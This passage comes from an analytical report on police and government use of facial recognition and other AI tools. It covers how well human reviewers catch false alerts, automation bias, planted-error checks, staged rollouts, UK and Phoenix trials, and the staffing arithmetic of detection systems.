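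The 24 passport officers who did this in their daily work got 48.1 per cent of the lists right, and 48 untrained people got 47.6 per cent. Seven specialist examiners, who make detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1 per cent. The examiners picked the wrong face less often than the others but overlooked a true match about as often, so they had a higher r and roughly the same m. Among the passport staff, years of service made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

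Many of the photographs were taken years apart, so ageing explains some of the errors. In a 1999 experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues, which used photographs taken minutes apart and lookalikes chosen by people, the error rate was only 30 per cent. But ageing made people worse only at finding a match when the list contained one, and White and colleagues found similar error rates when it didn't. They concluded that the software had made the reviewer's job harder by searching a huge database for similar faces. For the same reason, *Selecting police super-recognisers* used facial recognition software to choose the non-matching faces in its tests.

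Long candidate lists add to the risk. If a reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each stranger, and each judgement is independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 15 per cent on a list of eight and 48 per cent on a list of 32. The real increase is probably smaller, since faces further down the list look less like the suspect. Even so, South Wales Police wrongly arrested a Black man who had ranked 32nd on a list of possible matches for a stalking suspect, and paid him damages, according to Wilding (2026) in *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

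Reviewers may do better with the person in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people who were physically present and accepted 14 per cent of the "fraudulent" photographs. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly accept about nine of the 62 false alerts. An officer on the pavement has a similar advantage over one in the van, but usually only after the stop has begun.

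### When the software has already answered

A reviewer who opens an alert already knows that the software has matched the two faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, measured how much such a result sways people. In each of three experiments, 30 students compared 210 pairs of photographs, each with an on-screen label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent were wrong and the rest read "unresolved".

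In the first experiment, the researchers told participants to ignore the labels, but accuracy on pairs of different people still fell from 69 per cent with a correct label to 61 per cent with a wrong one. In the second, they warned participants that some labels were wrong and told them to check each pair carefully, which is roughly what a police force asks of a reviewer. Participants correctly rejected 69 per cent of the different-person pairs marked "unresolved" but only 48 per cent of those marked "same". At those rates, 62 false alerts would lead to 19 wrong interventions if marked "unresolved" and 32 if marked "same".

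In the third experiment, participants saw no wrong labels for the first two-thirds of the session, so they had good reason to trust the labels. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one, compared with a gap of 22 points in the second experiment. Police reviewers are more like the participants in the third experiment, because their software is usually right. But the estimate is rough, because each participant saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label in the final part, for a total of 30 judgements.

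People also get worse at spotting something they rarely see. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people missed more mismatched photographs when only a tenth of the pairs were mismatches. By the Metropolitan Police's count, about one in 200 of its alerts is false. Better software would make false alerts rarer still, which could lower r, the share of them that reviewers catch, though the police might still make fewer mistakes overall. If false alerts fell from 62 to six and r fell from 80 to 48 per cent, wrong interventions would fall from 12 to about three.

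Reviewers in other fields also fail to correct faulty software. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions using software recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) call human review of police AI "a condition to be tested, not assumed". They developed KnifeHunter, which matches photographs of seized knives to a catalogue. Police forces across the UK have used it, and a person confirms every match, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. They also tested systems that describe body-worn camera footage. Their own system did best on most measures, but 13.6 per cent of the events it reported had no support in the recording, and it attributed 27.7 per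 cent of the speech to the wrong speaker. They propose that a person check this output against the footage, but haven't yet tested how many errors a person would catch.

### When people and software do better together

A reviewer's contribution depends partly on whether the reviewer or the software is better at the task alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

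People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

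Good face-matching software now outperforms most untrained people, so these results suggest that giving an average reviewer the final say, as in the Metropolitan Police example above, would make the system less accurate overall. But overall accuracy counts a wrongful stop and a missed suspect equally, and a police force has good reason to weigh them differently. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

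In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found that one way of combining people and software was more accurate than either alone. They asked people to rate 20 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different to certainly the same. The specialists and the fingerprint examiners had three months. The measure of accuracy, called AUC, is the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

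| Who judged the pairs | Number tested | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker checks | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with a natural gift for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, alone | – | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner averaged with the best algorithm | 57 | 1.00 |

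Averaging one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's scores worked better than averaging two examiners' ratings, probably because people and software make different mistakes. The examiners were also rarely confident and wrong, giving the highest "same person" rating to fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs that showed different people.

This is good evidence for combining examiners' ratings with an algorithm's, but not that checking alerts works. The examiners rated the pairs without knowing the algorithm's answer, and a computer combined the two afterwards. A reviewer who opens an alert has already seen the algorithm's answer. The researchers also chose pairs that people and older algorithms had found difficult, whereas a police reviewer has to catch the current algorithm's false matches. The examiners had three months to rate 20 pairs, which is more time than most officers can spend.

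### Two checks that failed

In January 2026, officers from Hampshire Constabulary arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the Southampton home he shares with his parents. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, where he says he has never been. Their retrospective facial recognition search had matched CCTV footage of the burglar to a photograph of Choudhury on the Police National Database. The database held the photograph because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police held him for nearly ten hours after the January arrest and released him at 2 a.m.

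In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth report that Thames Valley Police arrested Choudhury after a facial recognition match. The force told them that the investigating officers had first made their "own visual assessment" of the images. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He also says the officers who came to interview him said they could tell from the footage and his picture that he was not the suspect.

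If that is right, different officers reached opposite conclusions from much the same images. The earlier officers may have seen a resemblance because the software had led them to expect one, as the students did in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments. Nobody can establish this, because no officer recorded a judgement before learning of the match. The force told Choudhury in writing that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but maintained that it was lawful and rested on the officers' own comparison. Both explanations could be true if the software's mistake influenced the officers. Choudhury is claiming damages from both forces.

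In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), lists warning signs that he says officers ignored, including the distance from the burglary and Choudhury's lack of any convictions. Gould is arguing his client's case, but the point about distance is sound. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs from across the country, so a search can easily find a convincing lookalike who lives nowhere near the crime. A local address would have given the match some independent support. Choudhury also offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, which an investigator could have checked before an arrest.

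Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who trains super-recognisers, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley has about 40 and consulted none before the arrest. One of them might well have noticed the differences. But *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, which compared super-recognisers with forensic examiners, found that super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and tend to answer "same person". Examiners are slower and don't share this tendency. Super-recognisers may therefore be better suited to finding suspects in footage, and examiners to rejecting false matches.

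In 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, and better examiners might not have helped him. The next check, establishing his identity, should have corrected the error quickly, but officers questioned him for more than 20 minutes, according to Wilding.

The force's barrister told the High Court, in Thompson's unsuccessful challenge to its policy, that misidentification was "a vanishingly small problem". Ten known false alerts a year in London is a small number. But F × (1 − r) counts wrong interventions and doesn't measure how bad each one is, so Thompson's 20 minutes and Choudhury's ten hours would each count as one. A force can reduce the harm without changing r by correcting its mistakes sooner.

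### Can a promise of review make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, partly because of automation bias. As a result, he says, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security. Without the promise of oversight, an agency would have to defend the algorithm itself. The policies also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to whoever was operating the system.

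Research for the Home Office found that, at certain settings, the Police National Database's facial recognition software had a false positive rate of 5.5 per cent for Black faces, 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white faces. Wilding reports that British police forces knew about the bias but lobbied to keep using those settings because they produced more possible matches. The forces argued that the risk was small because people made the final decision.

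If reviewers reject the same share of false matches in every group, they reduce the number of errors but not the ratio between groups, which stays at nearly 140 to one for Black and white faces. To bring the false-match rate for Black faces down to the software's unreviewed rate for white faces, they would have to reject 99.3 per cent of the false matches of Black people. No group of participants in White and colleagues' experiments came close to that.

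Green's critics can reply that well-designed review does reduce error. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better with AI than without it, and Phillips and colleagues' examiners improved on the best algorithm. The New Zealand supermarket trial provides some evidence from ordinary use. Of its 1,742 alerts, 534 were not confirmed matches, yet staff approached the wrong person only nine times. Staff may have had an easier job than police reviewers, because they could have known some offenders by sight. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) explains that people are far better at recognising familiar faces than unfamiliar ones.

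This evidence is enough to reject the idea that people can never oversee these systems, but it does not justify relying on an untested check. Green would allow human oversight, but he would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before adopting the algorithm. Under that rule, the police forces that defended the database settings would have needed a measured r for each ethnic group, and the Choudhury case suggests they would have struggled to produce reassuring values.

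### Making the check testable

An organisation can measure r directly by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the workflow. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, are trying a version of this with software that drafts reports from body-worn camera audio. Ann O'Brien, a city councilwoman, told ABC15 (2026) that every draft contains a deliberate error, which the officer must find before signing the report.

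This should make officers read their drafts, but an officer who knows that each draft contains one planted error can stop reading carefully after finding it. Planting errors in a random selection of drafts would avoid this. The department would also learn more if it recorded how many planted errors officers miss on the first attempt, and if it made those errors resemble the software's real mistakes. Officers who can spot an absurd sentence may still miss a plausible one that attributes a statement to the wrong person.

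For facial recognition, the seeds would be pairs of lookalikes, ideally taken from the system's own past false alerts. White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into real candidate lists, which would measure m in the same way. If a force plants 100 false matches over several months and reviewers reject 80, its estimate of r is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It should then expect between 7 and 17 wrong interventions from 62 false alerts. The system must reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone goes looking for the person. Seeds also make false matches more common, which may help keep reviewers alert. Airport security uses the same method, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

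In a blind second review, the pair goes to someone who doesn't know what the software or the first reviewer decided. To hide the software's answer, the force has to mix alerts with other pairs, because a reviewer who sees only alerts knows that the software matched every pair. If two reviewers each reject 80 per cent of false alerts independently, only two or three of the 62 get through, but if both are fooled by the same 12 lookalikes, all 12 do. The force can find out which case is closer to the truth by giving both reviewers the same seeds. Giving a second person a veto also raises m, which is another reason to measure both rates.

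In the United States, police arrested Steve Talley for bank robbery after his estranged ex-wife identified him in CCTV footage. An FBI facial examiner agreed with her, and Talley spent almost two months in maximum-security detention for crimes he had not committed. A specialist's second opinion can be wrong, and it is not independent evidence if the specialist knows what the first person concluded.

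Forces should also record how often reviewers override the software, but the figure is easy to misread. The override rate is (rF + mT) ÷ (F + T), or 28 per cent in the example with 62 false alerts and 173 true ones. Reviewers who ignored the images and rejected 28 per cent of alerts at random would produce the same rate. An override rate near zero could mean that the software is almost always right or that the reviewers accept everything. Forces can use seeds to distinguish between these explanations.

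Time per case is easier to record, since the system can log when a reviewer opens an alert and when they decide. White and colleagues note that trained examiners' advantage is clearest when they have more time to look. A reviewer who accepts most alerts within a second or two is probably not comparing features. Fysh and Bindemann report that, under guidance for European border gates, one operator is expected to supervise as many as seven gates at a time, which leaves little time for each traveller. A force can't decide how many reviewers a system needs without knowing how r changes with the time available.

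Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject alerts. If rejecting one means writing a justification to a senior officer, while accepting it takes one click, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept. The officers who meet the suspect need some authority too. Hampshire's officers arrested Choudhury, but he waited in a cell for Thames Valley's officers to come and question him. The arresting officers could have had instructions to compare his face with the footage when they met him at the door, and to ring the other force if he didn't look like the man in it.

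The rules also have to cover a reviewer who can't decide before a passer-by moves out of reach. If the default is to stop the person, the undecided cases lower r. If the default is to let them go, some wanted people will get away, and the force should count them in m.

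## Staged rollout from trial to routine use

An organisation that knows how often its software and reviewers make mistakes still has to decide how many people to expose to those mistakes. A careful organisation starts with a small group and expands in stages. Before each stage, the system must pass a gate, which is a condition set in advance.

| Stage | What the organisation learns | Who bears the cost of an error | Gate before the next stage |
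|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the system handles live cases, but nobody acts on its output | How many alerts to expect, and how they compare with human decisions | The organisation, which pays for two processes and uses one | Error rates on real cases within a set limit for every group |
| Small pilot: a person reviews every output | How often reviewers catch mistakes, and how long they take | Reviewers, and the few people they wrongly approach | Measured reviewer error rates, and enough staff for the expected workload |
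| Warnings without penalties | Whether notices reach the right people, and whether behaviour changes | People who receive a worrying letter they did not deserve | Few wrong warnings in an independent check of a sample |
| Limited sanctions | Whether penalties are correct and appeals work | People wrongly penalised, until somebody corrects the mistake | Few successful appeals, and quick refunds |
| Wider use | Which errors are too rare to appear in a pilot | Anyone the system covers | Repeated checks for as long as the system runs |

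These stages suit fines better than arrests. A road authority can start by sending drivers warning letters, but police can't just warn a man wanted for rape, so live facial recognition tends to go straight from tests on staff to real arrests. A force can still limit the harm at first by using a short watchlist of serious offenders.

### What shadow running can show

In shadow running, an agency runs the system on live cases and hides its output from the staff who decide them. Suppose a benefit agency does this with 10,000 claims. Caseworkers and the model each flag 700, and 300 claims are on both lists. The agency can ignore those 300 when comparing the two methods, because both found them. It needs to investigate the 400 claims that only the model flagged and the 400 that only the caseworkers flagged. If investigators find that 120 of the model-only claims and 80 of the caseworker-only claims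 were wrong, the model would find 40 more bad claims for the same number of investigations.

The agency should also investigate a random sample of the claims that neither the system nor caseworkers flagged, or it will not learn what both miss. Amsterdam did something close to shadow running when it tested Smart Check on past welfare applications, but the results did not hold up in the live pilot. Shadow running also can't show how caseworkers will behave once they see the scores.

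Police have a harder time running live facial recognition this way, because officers would have to let wanted people walk past. Their tests with staff volunteers avoid this problem but can't show how many people on the watchlist use a given street.

### Phone-detection cameras in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales took its phone-detection cameras through most of these stages. In a pilot from January to June 2019, the cameras checked 8.5 million vehicles and caught more than 100,000 drivers using a phone illegally, or about one in 85. The state fined none of them. It began sending warning letters on 1 December 2019 and fines of A$344 with five penalty points on 1 March 2020.

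The cameras photograph drivers through the windscreen. Software discards the images that appear to show no offence, and trained staff look at the rest before the state issues a penalty.

If fines deter drivers from using their phones, the share of fines that are wrong can rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the software flags 90 per cent of phone users and 1 per cent of other drivers, and that reviewers let through 5 per cent of the false alerts. With one driver in 85 on the phone, about 4 per cent of fines would be wrong. If phone use then fell to a tenth of that level, about 32 per cent would be wrong, even though the number of wrong fines had hardly changed. A rollout gate based on the share of wrong fines would therefore stop the programme because it had reduced phone use. A limit on wrong fines per million vehicles would avoid this, though drivers who are fined will still care about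 the share.

The warning period gives drivers time to change their habits. It also tests whether the state can link a photograph to the right vehicle and address. Complaints are a poor measure of accuracy at this stage, because someone who receives a warning with no penalty has little reason to dispute it. A separate team could measure accuracy by rechecking a random sample of the photographs that led to warnings.

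In July 2024 the state began using the same cameras to fine people for not wearing seatbelts, this time without a warning period. The government pointed out that seatbelts had been compulsory for more than 50 years. That means drivers didn't need time to learn the rule, but it doesn't show that the cameras were ready. Spotting a dark strap against a dark shirt is a different task from spotting a phone, and reviewers also need to learn it.

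In 2023 neighbouring Queensland, which uses similar cameras, admitted that it had wrongly given about 1,800 people double penalty points for seatbelt offences, and some had lost their licences. The fault was in how the state applied the points, not in what the cameras had detected. Neither shadow running nor warning letters would have revealed it, since neither involves penalty points. This is a good reason to begin sanctions on a small scale and check each penalty from start to finish.

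Human verification did not prevent errors in Baltimore, where a police officer had to approve every speed-camera ticket. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported that one driver had received a speeding ticket even though his car was stopped at a red light. Consultants who audited the city's cameras that year found that more than 10 per cent of the tickets were wrong, about 40 times the rate the city had claimed. The city kept the audit secret until the newspaper obtained it in 2014.

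California has since written into law what speed cameras must achieve, so cities knew the standard before they bought any. The 2023 act lets six cities run the cameras as a five-year pilot, starting with 60 days of warnings. If a camera has not measurably reduced speeding at its location within 18 months, the city must stop using it there or take other steps to slow the traffic.

### Type approval

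Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, British courts can use a speed camera's reading as evidence only if the Home Secretary has approved that type of device, a step known as type approval, and the police have met any conditions of the approval. Testers compare the device with a more accurate instrument in the laboratory and on the road, where its readings must be within 2 mph at speeds up to 66 mph and within 3 per cent at higher speeds. Most fixed cameras also take two photographs a known time apart, so anyone can check the speed from the distance the car moved between them.

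Once a speed camera is approved, the prosecution does not have to prove how radar works in every case. A driver can still argue that the police set up or maintained a particular camera badly. Approval covers one version of a device, so a manufacturer that changes how the device measures speed may need a new approval.

British law has no equivalent of type approval for facial recognition alerts. The police don't normally need one in court, because officers identify the person by other means and prosecute on other evidence. But an alert affects the person they stop long before any trial. Type approval would also be harder to design for face matching than for speed cameras. A speed camera's error in miles per hour is much the same on any straight road, whereas a face-matching system's false alert rate depends on the length of the watchlist and on who walks past. An approval would have to specify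 the software version, the threshold and the longest permitted watchlist.

### Six months at London stations

British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at London stations on 11 February 2026. British Transport Police (2026) said the trial would last six months and promised to evaluate the technology's effectiveness on the railways, its effect on public safety and the public's response, with a full assessment at the end. The trial policy requires staff to monitor arrests, charges, repeat offenders and crime in the areas the cameras cover. Its chapter on performance metrics gives a guide figure for only one result, a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent or less.

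The cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments between February and July and raised one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, citing figures obtained by Liberty Investigates. Although the trial found nobody, it easily met the only numerical standard in that chapter, a limit of 0.1 per cent, which would have allowed about 500 false alerts.

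At the rate Essex Police reported in 2026, half a million faces would have produced about 245 alerts. The watchlist probably explains more of the difference than the software does. Police in Western Australia used the same NEC algorithm and got 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces, Biometric Update also reported. British Transport Police said in its answers to common questions that its list would contain only people of interest to the force, using only custody images it held itself. Few of them may have passed through the right station on the right day. The force could check this by using its volunteer tests to see whether the cameras recognised listed people who walked past.

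On 10 August, before the full assessment, British Transport Police announced that it would extend the trial to November and include Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). By then, the public had known for more than six weeks that the first 330,000 faces had produced no correct alerts. The force told Biometric Update that it had deliberately begun with a limited watchlist and had since refined the list, the locations, the equipment and the procedures.

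Trying a longer watchlist was sensible, since the short one had probably caused the poor result. But the extension involved so many changes that it was a second trial and needed its own target. Without one, a few arrests by November could look like success only because the first six months had produced none.

Officers at the deployments arrested people for offences including assault, theft and carrying an offensive weapon, and found some people wanted by the courts. None of those arrests came from an alert, so the force was right to leave them out of the system's results. The arrests also give some idea of what the same officers could achieve on a station concourse without the cameras.

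British Transport Police's project team submitted its data protection assessment on 10 February, the day before the first deployment, which left little time for a check that should come before a trial. The form, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026), requires approval from the force's data protection officer before anyone processes personal data, but the approval boxes are blank in the published copy. The officer may have approved it elsewhere. When the trial began, the team was also still building a dashboard to show the ethnic make-up of the watchlist, which would help spot unequal treatment.

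### A hundred handheld devices

The Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot of handheld facial recognition began on 17 November 2026, is due to end in May 2027 and has no results yet. The force is giving devices to 100 trained officers, who can photograph someone and search its custody images for the face, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. Officers may do this when they don't know, or reasonably doubt, who someone is and need to find out for a law enforcement purpose. They may also use the devices to identify people in custody and assess any risk to them or others.

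The mayor had disclosed the plan in February, in answer to questions from Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. Her press release, *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (London Assembly, 2026), put the budget at about £763,000, or £7,630 per device. The force's website said at the time that it did not use this kind of facial recognition.

The pilot is meant to assess whether the devices help officers identify wanted people quickly and check what people say about their identity. It therefore needs to measure errors as well as speed. The custody database is far larger than a street watchlist, so at the same match threshold, a person who is not in it is more likely to be matched to somebody else. But people whose identity officers doubt are probably more likely than passers-by to have a custody photograph. The force could measure the combined effect by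 comparing each result with a fingerprint check, which British police can already do with handheld readers.

It should also publish who gets scanned. The London Assembly cites a Big Brother Watch finding that non-white people in South Wales were almost four times as likely as white people to be scanned this way. Even perfectly accurate software would not remove this difference, because officers choose whom to photograph.

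The Metropolitan Police plan to add searches of another database, the "Unsolved Crime Cache", after the pilot. If its images come from crime scenes, they will often be of lower quality than custody photographs, and a pilot using only custody photographs will provide little evidence of how often the crime-scene images cause false matches. The new database should have its own period of shadow running.

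Other forces have not waited for London's results. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that Merseyside Police said they had used the technology on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area. This seems to conflict with the later report that concern about overdue custody photographs had kept Merseyside from deploying facial recognition, unless that report meant only live cameras. South Wales and Gwent police have already adopted handheld searches, and West Yorkshire has explored them. Motorola says more than half of British forces use its policing app, which can include the feature, so adding it may require no new hardware and attract little scrutiny.

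### Drafted reports in Phoenix

The Phoenix police are testing Draft One, report-drafting software from the American company Axon. Their 90-day pilot began on 1 October 2026 and ends on 31 December. It covers patrol officers in one precinct, the Family Investigations Bureau and a unit that investigates assaults. When the pilot ends, the department will decide whether to extend it or move towards using the software everywhere.

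According to ABC15, the measures for patrol officers are overtime, response times, calls answered, arrests, how often officers switch on their cameras and how long they take to write reports. For investigators, the department will track case outcomes, writing time and two kinds of overtime. Neither list includes errors in the reports.

Case outcomes are a poor measure of whether reports are accurate. A prosecutor might drop a case because of a false statement in a report, but that could happen months after the pilot ends, and prosecutors drop cases for many other reasons. If a report leaves out something a suspect said, the omission might never visibly affect the outcome. Even the expected time saving is uncertain. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire, and reported in 2024 that it did not make officers faster at writing reports.

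Phoenix's current measures may show the hours saved, but they don't directly measure errors. The city could do so without much extra work. Besides counting the planted mistakes that officers miss, it could take 100 finished reports written with the software and 100 written without it, and ask someone who doesn't know which are which to compare them with the recordings. The council could then decide whether the hours saved were worth any increase in errors.

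### When a trial is only a trial in name

Police forces sometimes call an operation a trial when its consequences for the public are the same as in routine use. Yeung and Li criticise the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition deployments between 2016 and 2019 for this reason. Officers routinely approached anyone the system flagged, and the people they arrested faced real legal consequences, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. Yeung and Li support testing in real settings, but want it to meet rigorous legal, ethical and scientific standards.

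Calling a deployment a trial makes it easier to accept, because the word implies that it will end and somebody will judge the results. In the legal mandate for its early deployments of live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police promised an independently accredited assessment followed by a public consultation. But the force adopted the technology permanently in January 2020, and the Home Office did not open its consultation on a new law until December 2025. British Transport Police began their own trial the day before that consultation closed. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the force would engage with the findings (*British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*, 2026).

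Sunk costs, such as the £320,000 that British Transport Police had already spent, then make it harder to stop. An organisation can't recover this money whatever it does next, so the decision should depend only on future costs and benefits. But a manager who stops the trial has to explain what the money achieved, and can avoid this by extending the trial and saying that the results are still to come. Staff also get used to the system, and ministers may have promised savings from it.

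### Why limits should come first

An organisation can resist this pressure by deciding, before it sees the results, which results would make it stop. Nobody's reputation is tied to the answer yet, and supporters and critics can argue about what would be good enough without knowing which side the results will support.

An early limit could have been useful at the London stations. Suppose British Transport Police had decided to keep the cameras only if they found at least one listed person per 50,000 faces. By the rule of three, cameras that good would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding nobody among 150,000 faces. The force scanned about 28,000 faces per deployment on average, so it could have stopped, or paused to redesign the watchlist, during the sixth of its 18 deployments. By 330,000 faces, the chance of finding nobody would have been less than one in 700.

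The same rule shows whether a pilot is large enough to test its limit. The Home Office set a target of 0.1 per cent (one in 1,000) for false alerts in its trial at Holyhead in November 2025. The trial scanned about 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. That was enough to meet the target, because 3,000 faces without a false alert would have put the upper bound on the rate at one in 1,000. A target of one in 100,000 would have required 300,000 faces, which could have taken years to scan at a quiet port.

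A police force doesn't need to know how well a new system works to decide how many wrongful stops it would tolerate for each wanted person it finds. Fixing that limit before a trial might lead the force to reject a useful system because of bad luck or a fault it could easily repair. However, the force can revise the limit, provided that it publishes the new one before collecting more data and doesn't count the old results towards it.

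The pilot's limits should cover benefits as well as errors, because a system that never raises an alert will meet any limit on false alerts, and one that flags everyone will find every offender. The organisation also has to name someone with the authority to stop the pilot, preferably someone who did not propose it.

### Should police pause general-purpose AI?

Relins and Birks (2026) propose a stricter requirement for general-purpose AI, which is built on large language models and will attempt almost any task described in words. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 preprint still awaiting peer review, the two University of Leeds researchers call for police to pause its operational use until there are methods for evaluating it on specific policing tasks and enough findings to show how it behaves on them. They want an independent regulator to develop that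 evidence, decide when it is sufficient and require new tests whenever a model changes.

Relins and Birks begin their argument with how developers make older, narrow systems. To build face-matching software, developers have to define a correct match and collect examples, which also gives them a way to measure errors. But a police force can give a language model a new task by writing a few sentences, without deciding what a correct answer would be. The output may be a long summary in which each statement is true but an important fact is missing. They also doubt that human review solves the problem. To find what a summary has left out, a reviewer may have to read all the original documents, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

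They argue that a face-matching system has a known error rate and research on when it fails, while nobody has comparable information about a language model in a particular police task. They expect some people to object that all AI is uncertain and that ordinary safeguards can manage the risk, and this difference is their answer. They also think the evidence has to come before deployment, because sunk costs and promised savings will make it difficult to withdraw the system afterwards.

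The proposal would cover more than chatbots. Relins and Birks count any system that uses a general-purpose model at any step, however specialised it looks. Draft One, which Axon built on an OpenAI model, would therefore fall under the pause if Phoenix adopted it.

The case for limited use is that it can produce some evidence that isn't available anywhere else. Relins and Birks themselves write that findings from one setting transfer poorly to another, so each deployment must generate its own evidence "under operational conditions". A complete ban on operational use would make some of that evidence impossible to collect. If the software does free officers to answer calls, a pause would also delay that benefit, and some staff may use public chatbots without permission while they wait for an approved tool.

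Shadow running would settle part of this disagreement. The software could draft reports from real recordings while officers wrote their own, and researchers could count the false statements and omissions in both. A force could do this during a pause, because no draft would enter a case file. The comparison would also show that accuracy can be measured for at least some uses of general-purpose AI, since researchers can check a report against the recording. Accuracy is harder to measure for a task such as assessing how much danger a child is in.

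Shadow running cannot show whether officers would become careless or whether a fluent draft would change what they remember. To test for these effects, a force would need a small pilot with planted errors and a fixed end date. Draft One is an easier case for human review than Relins and Birks suggest in their general argument, because the officer was present at the events in the report, while an analyst checking a summary of 1,000 documents has no such first-hand knowledge.

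A task-by-task pause on general-purpose AI until forces have passed the shadow stage is therefore easier to defend than one that also rules out small pilots. Either pause needs a clearer end point than Relins and Birks provide. They call their standard concrete and achievable, but leave the future regulator to decide how much evidence is enough. Unless the regulator sets error limits for each task early on, supporters of the software could claim that the evidence was already good enough, and opponents could always ask for more.

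## Deciding whether to keep, move or cut investigators

Managers often expect a better detection system to need fewer people. Whether it does depends on how those people spend their time, which an organisation can set out in one sum:

staff hours = (alerts × checking time) + (confirmed cases × investigation time) + appeals + audits + cases the machine misses

Fewer false alerts mean less checking. But a system that finds more offenders also produces more confirmed cases to investigate, and an investigation usually takes far longer than a check.

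### When better software needs more investigators

Suppose a benefit agency handles 100,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its old model raises 2,000 alerts and catches 300 of the frauds. A new one raises 1,000 alerts and catches 600. For illustration, assume that:

- checking an alert takes half an hour, and reviewers always judge it correctly;
- investigating a confirmed case takes 20 hours;
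- one confirmed case in ten leads to an appeal, which takes ten hours;
- audits of the system take 200 hours a month;
- tip-offs reveal a tenth of the frauds the model misses, and each of these also takes 20 hours to investigate;
- a full-time employee works 140 hours a month.

| Work | Hours a month, old model | Hours a month, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking alerts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Investigating confirmed cases | 6,000 | 12,000 |
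| Appeals | 300 | 600 |
| Audits | 200 | 200 |
| Investigating missed frauds after tip-offs | 1,400 | 800 |
| Total | 8,900 | 14,100 |
| Full-time staff needed | 64 | 101 |

The new model finds twice as many frauds as the old one, with a precision of 60 per cent instead of 15. The agency needs half as many reviewers but more investigators, 91 instead of 53. If it keeps only 64 staff, its backlog will grow by about 250 cases a month.

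The result reverses if nobody can dismiss a false alert quickly. If every alert needs a 20-hour investigation, the old model creates 40,000 hours of work a month and the new one 20,000. An agency therefore can't predict the effect on staffing until it knows how much of their time its investigators spend on false alerts.

Live facial recognition takes a lot of staff time even when its alerts are correct. Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told the New Statesman that one deployment uses about 15 officers. In the Croydon pilot, the Metropolitan Police made one arrest every 35 minutes. With 15 officers present, that would be nearly nine officer-hours per arrest, not counting the time to interview the suspect or prepare a case file. This may still be quicker than finding wanted people by ordinary methods, but a force has to count the hours for both to know.

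### Keeping specialists in London

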